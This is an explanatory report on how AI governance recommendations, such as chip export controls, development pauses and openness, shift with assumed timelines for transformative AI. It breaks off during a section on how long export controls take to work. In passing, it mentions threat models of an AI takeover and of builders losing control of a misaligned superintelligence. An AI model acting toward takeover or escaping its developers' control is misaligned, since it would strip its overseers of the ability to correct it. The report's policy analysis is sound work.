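# AI Governance Recommendations That Reverse Depending on Assumed Timelines

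## What are AI timelines, and how uncertain are they at the end of 2026?

AI governance covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that people use to try to steer the development of artificial intelligence. Much of the advice in this field depends on a timeline, which is a guess at how long it will take to develop transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Someone who expects machines to outdo human experts within three years will often recommend different measures from someone who expects it in thirty, and on a few questions, such as chip exports or a pause in development, the two may recommend opposite ones. Since nobody knows the date, a timeline is best given as a probability distribution over years. Timelines are short if transformative AI arrives within about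 five years, long if it arrives after about 2035, and medium in between.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that is better than people at nearly everything. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, regardless of when it starts. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

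### A date for what?

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley but cannot say at which step they entered it. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems already count as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but grants that the question is now debatable. He prefers to forecast when the world will change dramatically, because that change is likely to disrupt plans that mature after it.

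Forecasts can differ by decades depending on which threshold they use. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, whose median forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For full automation of labour, the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, offers two explanations for the 69-year gap. Full automation requires deployment across the economy as well as capability, and survey answers vary with the wording of the question. If the first explanation is right, the two forecasts are consistent, and respondents expect employers to take decades to make full use of capable machines. If the second is right, part of the gap comes from the wording, and neither year deserves much trust.

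Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it starts to have measurable effects on work, security or politics. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The lag for AI may be much shorter because software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its release in late 2022. Even so, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

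### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest way to estimate AI timelines is to survey the people who build AI systems. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median year they gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But AI specialists are not specialists in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of older forecasts which found that people tended to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, though the analysis relied on limited data.

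Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the guesses of many participants and reward accuracy. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platform questions must be possible to settle, so they define AGI by a list of concrete feats, which is easier to satisfy than the broad idea. This probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. Participants who bet real money also have to lock it up until the question resolves, which may take decades.

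Compute models base timelines on computing power. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs and projected when developers would be able to train an AI system on a matching scale. Her median estimate was around 2050, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them shift the forecast by decades. Later analysts using newer trend data in such models got central estimates around 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. Under a wide range of his assumptions, the step from AI that helps a little with research to AI that replaces the researchers takes a few years.

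Other forecasters extend a measured trend. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the tasks take a human professional. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. Extending this trend grounds the forecast in measurements, but it assumes there will be no breakthrough or plateau. Developers may also improve their systems on the measured tasks without improving them as much on other work.

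Investment is indirect evidence about AI timelines. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect a lot from it. But this evidence is not independent of published forecasts, because the firms that spend the most also tend to predict the earliest dates. A firm may also invest only because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first.

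None of these methods has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking that takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for the arrival of AGI. Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to this one. In a tournament on existential risk, proven generalist forecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument. The RAND review's verdict on this point is hard to dispute, although the review is not systematic and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction.

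Nearer predictions can at least be graded. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasting groups, looks at the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich grades his own predictions a year later. Of the ten he made in 2025, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. His list for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027", which he doesn't define, so nobody can grade it. Forecasts like that lend some support to Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that vague promises about a distant future can't be verified but continue to attract money and attention. The complaint applies less to forecasters who name a capability and a year.

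### Two distributions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord presents his own timeline distribution alongside Kokotajlo's from earlier in 2026.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
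| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years ahead |

The 80% interval excludes the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. Both curves peak early and then decline over decades, so any single year is a poor summary. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that the threshold would be crossed by then. His distribution assigned 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

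The medians are eight years apart, but part of the gap may come from their different thresholds. An AI could match top experts inside a laboratory some time before the pace of science doubles. Both forecasts cover a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo, whose timelines are short, gave a 10% probability to dates more than about 25 years away, while Ord, whose median falls in the long range, still gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Ord recommends holding "broad timelines" rather than choosing between short and long ones.

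### What changed in 2026

AI systems were already useful assistants to researchers well before the latest round of forecasts. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. If that task length has kept doubling every seven months, it is now about sixteen hours, or two working days. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in 2026, the later Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers.

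Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revises its dates about every quarter. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, the group had grown wary of relying on METR's task lengths because nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

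The simple form of the calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the automated-coder threshold. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. With the doubling time of 3.5 months that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the result is late 2027. With the original five months but a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it is 2030. Uncertainty in today's measurements alone therefore shifts the date by more than two years.

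On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

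*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of capability progress might be a bigger change than it sounds. Capability progress comes from growth in training compute and in software efficiency. If only software has sped up, its pace must have more than doubled to double the total, and Cotra puts the factor at two to three. Software discoveries need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the discoveries takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which pushes the figure towards ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If such gains compound, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, each step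 multiplies the error in the one before it, and little of the argument would hold if the initial acceleration were only 1.1 or 1.4 times. Cotra has not seen the redacted evidence either.

The AI Futures Project responded within a week. Its next milestone after the automated coder is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027, and they put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They concede that their model missed badly, because even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they infer from METR's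 work. The team changed its dates because of one partly redacted document about one company. Their forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Others changed their timelines less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under half and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

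Some forecasts still put AGI decades away. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, and Lee reports that their median forecast for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Apart from the cost cap, that bar is hardly higher than Kokotajlo's, yet the panel's median is twenty years later than his, a gap too large for definitions to explain. The poll came before METR's findings, which may have changed some panelists' forecasts since.

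The remaining disagreement is empirical, and Sarma and colleagues trace it to whether larger versions of present systems will suffice for AGI, how quickly new capabilities spread through the economy, and how quickly AI improves once it does the research itself. METR's findings bear mostly on the last of these, mainly for tasks with clear answers, and leave the speed of economic change about as uncertain as before.

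Even so, the whole debate has shifted towards earlier dates. Ord credits the AI policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30 years. Many who now argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, about the same as the short timelines of that period. The panel's 2050, 24 years away, is closer to what people used to call a long timeline.

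## What makes a recommendation reverse, and is the date really the cause?

The wide spread of AI forecasts matters little for many policies. For example, training government staff to test AI systems is useful whenever transformative AI arrives, and more urgent if it arrives soon. In rarer cases the recommendation reverses, meaning that a change in the assumed timeline alone makes a beneficial policy harmful or a harmful one beneficial.

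A policy that becomes less important under a different timeline can easily be mistaken for one that has become harmful, because both change what people recommend. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of an effort if a given timeline turns out to be right. Low leverage is a reason to put the effort elsewhere, but not to oppose the policy. The distinction is less clear when policies compete for the same money or legislative time. A measure that does a little good can still be a mistake if it displaces one that would do more, so in those cases it should be judged against the next-best use of those resources.

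### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy has the value *a* if transformative AI comes soon and −*b* if it comes late, with *a* and *b* both positive. Someone who gives an early arrival the probability *p* expects the policy to be worth

*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This equals zero at the break-even probability, *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). People with a higher *p* should support the policy, and people with a lower *p* should oppose it. For a policy that helps only if AI comes late, the two sides swap.

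An invented policy with *a* = 10 and *b* = 4 has a break-even probability of 4/14, or about 29%. A forecaster who puts 50% on arrival within five years expects 5 − 2 = +3 and supports the policy. One who puts 20% on it expects 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 and opposes it. The two have the same values and agree on what the policy would do in each case. They disagree only on dates, and by no more than Kokotajlo and Ord do.

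Most changes in a forecast don't cross the break-even probability. A forecaster who drops from 60% to 40% still supports the invented policy. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most timeline updates make no difference to a strong intervention, and that an intervention that depends on every small update is probably too finicky to work on. Her point about small updates is fair, but whether a pause has a very low break-even probability depends on its *a* and *b*, and people dispute both.

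People with the same timeline can also disagree. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but weigh security against innovation differently. If the official puts the loss from the invented policy at 4 and the investor puts it at 15, the investor's break-even probability is 60%. When both give an early arrival a 50% chance, the official supports the policy and the investor opposes it, so comparing forecasts won't resolve their disagreement.

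The loss *b* is also harder to estimate than the gain. A disaster nobody prepared for is vivid, and people can trace it to the failure to prepare. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of premature regulation are diffuse and delayed: small firms struggle with compliance, a few large laboratories gain power, and researchers drop projects that nobody will count. An analyst who overlooks these harms will underestimate *b* and set the break-even probability too low. Exaggerating the gain also lowers it. If someone raises *a* from 10 to 1,000 by pointing to a possible catastrophe, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%, and almost any precaution passes.

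Splitting the future into "soon" and "late" also leaves out the years in between. To use invented numbers again, a policy could be worth −2 on short timelines, +6 on medium ones and −3 on long ones.

| Probability of short / medium / long | Expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | −0.6 | Oppose |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | +1.7 | Support |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | −1.1 | Oppose |

The forecasters with the shortest and longest timelines both oppose the policy, for opposite reasons, and only the forecaster with the middle timeline supports it. Some defenders of chip export controls make a roughly similar claim, since they expect the controls to matter most if transformative AI arrives before 2035.

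### How the passage of time changes the sign

Lead time is the delay between adopting a policy and its having an effect on AI systems. If the lead time is longer than the time left, the public pays for the policy without benefiting from it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there, so a government that subsidises a similar factory today will hardly change who has computing power in 2029. David Manheim makes this argument in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. Measures aimed at the same industry can have very different lead times, however. After other forum users objected, Manheim conceded that export controls probably do matter even if production policy doesn't.

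Legislators may wait longer to act than a law then needs to work. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, said in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, that Congress tends to react to complex technology only after it has had real-world effects, such as a catastrophe or job losses in key industries. If he is right, a planner should count a law's lead time from the first such shock.

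Long lead times undermine policies when AI comes soon, but several other mechanisms undermine them when it comes late. One is that a policy's effect may weaken over time. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class from scratch for around $20. Withholding the model could delay misuse by a few years at most, which is useful if the danger falls within those years. But weakening alone only reduces a policy's benefit towards zero, so a policy does net harm only if it also has drawbacks.

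The drawbacks of some measures build up each year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses strict security inside AI laboratories in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). Strict security would reduce the risk of hacking and insider threats if powerful AI were close. Over a long period, it would slow technological progress and make life unpleasant for staff, and the laboratories might eventually drop it as too burdensome. They would then have put up with the drawbacks for years and still lack the protection when they needed it.

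Weakening and accumulating costs reinforce each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy brings a benefit of 10 when transformative AI arrives and costs 1 for every year until then. If the benefit holds steady, the policy is worth having for any arrival within ten years. If the benefit halves every three years, the policy's value for an arrival after *T* years is

10 × 2^(−*T*/3) − *T*,

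which reaches zero just before the end of the fourth year. The same policy now suits only people with very short timelines.

Adaptation differs from ordinary weakening because the policy itself gives its target a reason to escape it. Manheim argues that a continuing chip embargo puts growing pressure on the Chinese government to subsidise a domestic industry. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, expects export controls to limit Chinese AI in the short term. He is less sure of their effect if there is no AGI by 2030, because he can imagine China building a chip industry in five years. Adaptation can make a policy harmful even if it costs nothing to run, since the rival may gain an industry it would otherwise have built later or not at all.

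People who give warnings can also lose credibility. Clark fears that if they dramatise a specific danger and it fails to appear, policymakers will take later warnings less seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims that AGI is near, has the same worry (*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*). The loss may come even before the predicted date. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. The best-known short-timeline forecasts at the time named 2027 or later. Still, people may keep listening to warnings that don't come true, as many do to campaigners against nuclear weapons, who have warned of nuclear war for decades although no such war has happened.

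Finally, some steps are hard to undo. In a retrospective excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark calls policy a ratchet because whatever power people give a government today becomes the floor of its power in the future. This is one reason he distrusts proposals to license AI developers or temporarily shut down AI development worldwide. If a government could repeal the first invented policy as soon as it proved unnecessary, cutting the loss from 4 to 1, the break-even probability would fall from 29% to 9%. The forecaster who gave an early arrival 20% would then support the policy.

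Waiting can be irreversible as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that opportunities to set up effective governance may not last indefinitely, and that early design choices and security protocols shape what later regulators can do. A government that delays to keep its options open may therefore lose some of them. Irreversibility makes the timeline matter more, but whether it favours action or delay depends on the case.

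### Eight worlds

The examples so far attribute each reversal to the date alone, but real recommendations also rest on other assumptions. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman sort American AI strategy by three questions. Will AI progress accelerate to superintelligence or plateau for an extended period? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or putting its resources into adoption because it expects to be able to imitate later?

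Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table shows whether three policies would serve the United States in each world. A dash means there is no clear verdict.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Export controls | Openness | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten to the limit of enforceability | Guard model weights, data and data centres | A deal is plausible but fragile |
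| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | – | Give allies and partners secure access, prevent wider spread | The US could slow down on its own |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy time | Keep the technology from rogue states and non-state actors | Hard to enforce, but the danger may make a deal more viable |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | – | Spread safe systems abroad before China fills the gap | Holding back is more appealing, but risky |
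| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Valuable, but should not hinder deployment abroad | Spread American and allied systems early, keep models secure | – |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | – | Share with partners, keep critical elements at home | – |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less benefit, and in extreme cases harmful | Open-source or widely license safe versions | – |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | – | Open-source models would probably dominate | – |

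Comparing two worlds that differ in only one respect shows which assumption changes a recommendation. Worlds 1 and 5 differ in AI progress, and export controls are valuable in both, though more urgent in World 1. Worlds 5 and 7 differ in how easy it is to catch up, and export controls are valuable in World 5 but weak or even harmful in World 7. When catching up is easy, China can get round the controls by replicating American technology, and the controls may only get in the way of spreading American systems abroad.

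When copying is easy, AI progress somewhat affects the case for export controls. In world 3 the controls can still delay a dangerous technology, while in world 7 there is less to gain from the delay. We can't tell from the matrix how much China's strategy matters to the case for export controls, because Sullivan and Feldman give explicit verdicts on them only for the four worlds in which China is racing.

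Advice on openness depends more on AI progress. Copying is easy and China is racing in both world 3 and world 7. In world 3, where superintelligence is within reach, Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to work with allies and China to keep the technology from irresponsible players. In world 7, where AI plateaus, they think the United States may do better to open-source safe versions of key systems, because it would gain little from secrecy. The advice reverses because of how powerful the technology becomes.

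The case for restraint depends on two of the questions, whether AI reaches superintelligence and whether China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman discuss slowing down only in the worlds with superintelligence. If China is racing, restraint requires an agreement with it. If China isn't racing, the United States could slow down alone, though in world 4 it would risk China racing in secret.

None of the three questions is about the date. Worlds 1 to 4 include superintelligence whether it arrives in 2029 or 2045. A plateau can also follow early advances, for example if AI doubles the pace of science by 2029 and then stalls well short of superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expects a lasting plateau may both say there is no hurry, but they have different reasons to care about what happens in the meantime. Only the first has reason to consider how publishing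 powerful models or letting a chip lead lapse might shape the conditions under which superintelligence eventually arrives.

### When the date stands in for something else

The assumptions in the matrix can also depend on one another. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that if advanced AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, the gap between leading AI powers and their followers could widen until middle powers never catch up. Superintelligence and difficult catch-up would then tend to occur together. Sullivan and Feldman also see a link between superintelligence and China's strategy, since China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first.

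Links of this kind can make the date look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose that, in any year, export controls are worth +6 if rivals would find it hard to catch up and −3 if they would find it easy. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that catching up will be hard if transformative AI comes soon, because rivals will have had little time, but only a 30% chance if it comes late. The expected value of the controls is then (0.8 × 6) − (0.2 × 3) = +4.2 for an early arrival and (0.3 × 6) − (0.7 × 3) = −0.3 for a late one. Her recommendation reverses with the timeline, even though the date makes no difference to the controls' value once the difficulty of catching up is fixed. If she learned that catching up is easy, she should oppose the controls however short her timeline.

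Labenz is doubtful about export controls after 2030 because he worries about how far China's chip industry will have come by then. The number of years is a rough guide to that progress, so evidence about Chinese chip factories should change his view more than a new AGI forecast would.

The American argument over regulation in the summer of 2026 also mixed the two. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presented this as support for David Sacks, the co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, who warns against "bureaucratic controls". The test result is narrow evidence about how quickly Chinese companies catch up, and it has little bearing on when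 transformative AI will arrive. Someone could conclude that regulating American firms would hand the lead to China whether they expected transformative AI in three years or thirty.

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that AI's rapid progress calls for stronger rules. In Anthropic's *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), he worries that early policy measures are at least a year out of step with that progress. Anthropic released the essay alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Amodei and Sacks want different things from Congress, but Amodei argues from the pace of the technology and Sacks from competition, so agreeing on a date might not change either man's position.

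### Takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment

Takeoff speed is another assumption that people often fold into the timeline. Sarma and colleagues compare two ways to define it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Paul Christiano uses economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. The two measures can give different results if an AI company makes rapid gains internally before it deploys anything.

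The speed of takeoff determines how much warning governments get. Suppose a law tightens automatically once AI systems pass certain dangerous tests. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and improves gradually, regulators may have years between the first alarming result and superintelligence. The law may barely have time to take effect if human-level AI arrives in 2045 and takeoff lasts a few weeks. An early arrival can therefore leave more time to react than a late one. Some researchers expect persistent bottlenecks, such as hardware or data, to put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence. On that view, even a very short timeline leaves time for slow policies.

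In August 2025 Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five major American companies were competing at the frontier and none had monopolised power. He added that this could change (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). A close race between companies is some evidence against a takeoff in which one project suddenly leaves the rest behind. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since five companies can approach it together as well as one can alone. It is also weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research, because none of the five had reached that point.

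Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If it is easy, the first company or country to build superintelligence gains an enormous advantage, but if it is very hard, the builder may lose control of the system. In world 1, Sullivan and Feldman consider both a new Manhattan Project and a mutual restraint agreement with China. The choice between them depends heavily on how hard alignment is, even if everyone agrees on the timeline. Sullivan and Feldman concede that if superintelligence comes within reach, their matrix may need a new axis for whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous.

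For people who think alignment is hard, the date may not change the recommendation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. It calls for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if there is the political will to do so. Its reasons are the risks of losing control of AI, terrorism and world war. It also acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. A reader who expects alignment to be easy will give the delayed benefits more weight, and may reject a halt even on the same timeline.

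Recommendations can also depend on variables other than the date. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders about AI and found deep technical uncertainty. They conclude that AI's future characteristics are unclear enough to allow radically different and often incompatible visions of the security landscape. A policy debate that considers only different dates will miss most of these differences.

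### When policy changes the date

The break-even formula assumes that the policy doesn't affect *p*, but some policies are meant to change it. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its short timelines, sets out a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. That date is a result of policy rather than the group's forecast. It doesn't imply that governments can wait, because the delay happens only if they act well before then.

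Evaluating a policy of this kind requires comparing the future with the policy to the future without it, each with its own probabilities. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within five years is 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one. Neither number alone can serve as *p* in the formula. The main benefit of the slowdown is lowering that chance from 50% to 20%, and the value of this reduction depends on what people do with the extra years.

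Forecasts can also change when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target that chipmakers planned around. Forecasts that AGI is near attract money and talent, which may bring it sooner, while forecasts that it is far off may encourage complacency. Marcus thinks claims that AGI was near also made governments covet the technology and use unreliable systems in war. If he is right, some people who hoped to slow AI down by warning of short timelines helped speed up its adoption.

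### Choosing a date to suit the policy

Because the date can decide the verdict, it is tempting to choose a forecast that gives the verdict one already wants. Published forecasts vary so widely that, for the invented policy with a break-even probability of 29%, a supporter can find one somewhat above that figure and an opponent can find a respectable one below it.

One sign of this is a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. According to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, people who call imminent AGI disproven often have a remarkably narrow window in mind, but then make policy as if AGI were certainly decades away. A disappointing model in 2025 may be a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2026, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive in 2032. Many policies would have to be in place by that later date.

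People can also be tempted to predict short timelines. An AI company can use a forecast of imminent AGI to raise money, and a campaigner can use one to get a meeting with a minister. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Ten forecasts from the same circle may contain little more information than two or three.

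None of this proves that the policy preference came first. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to take jobs at AI companies or campaign for regulation than people who find the idea far-fetched, so incentives alone are poor grounds for dismissing a forecast. A better check is to ask people for their timeline probabilities before anyone mentions a policy, then use the same probabilities for every policy. An official who treats AGI as close when discussing competition with China but remote when discussing safety testing is using two timelines and should have to explain why.

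## Do chip export controls help or backfire?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese progress in AI. The results so far suggest that the controls may help most if transformative AI is several years away, rather than imminent or distant. If it is only a year or two away, a new control may not have time to work. If it arrives a few years later, the control may leave China short of computing power when that matters most. If it arrives later still, China may by then have built a chip industry that it would otherwise have built more slowly or not at all.

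### What the United States controls

The main parts of an AI chip are a logic die, which does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic die. Nvidia, an American company, designs about 90% of the AI chips in data centres. TSMC makes the logic dies for these chips with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type.

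The American controls cover finished chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. They also limit which chips foreign factories can make for Chinese designers. Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia's best chips have less computing power and order more from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, but those chipmakers struggle to fill the orders without advanced lithography machines. A ban on chips alone would therefore be more likely to backfire than a ban on both chips and equipment.

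### Policy since October 2022

The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, on how the controls began. According to Miller, the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts then believed that language models would keep improving as long as developers added data, parameters and computing time. If so, a country without the best chips would fall behind.

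The Biden administration updated the controls in 2023 and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

In December 2025, President Trump said the government would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip well below Nvidia's best but more capable than Huawei's. Jake Sullivan, who had helped design the earlier controls, called the decision "nuts" in the *New York Times*. Under the government's conditions, sales to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy, sellers must check that the buyers are not military users, and the government takes 25% of the price. In late February 2026, no sales had been completed because the American security reviews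 and the Chinese import rules were both unfinished.

The most recent change tightens the controls. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them from a data centre in a third country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter reports the sale. And it formally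 rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

The rule also affects manufacturing. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is subject to control. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

Nvidia responded within weeks by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* also points to a remaining gap, since Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is working on further bills, including RASA and MATCH.

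### How long a control takes to work

A country under a chip ban keeps the chips it already has, and the ban works because those chips soon make up a small part of what the country would otherwise have owned. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If the total stock grows at the same rate, then after one year a country that loses all access today will have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%. That suggests a ban takes one to two years to have a large effect.

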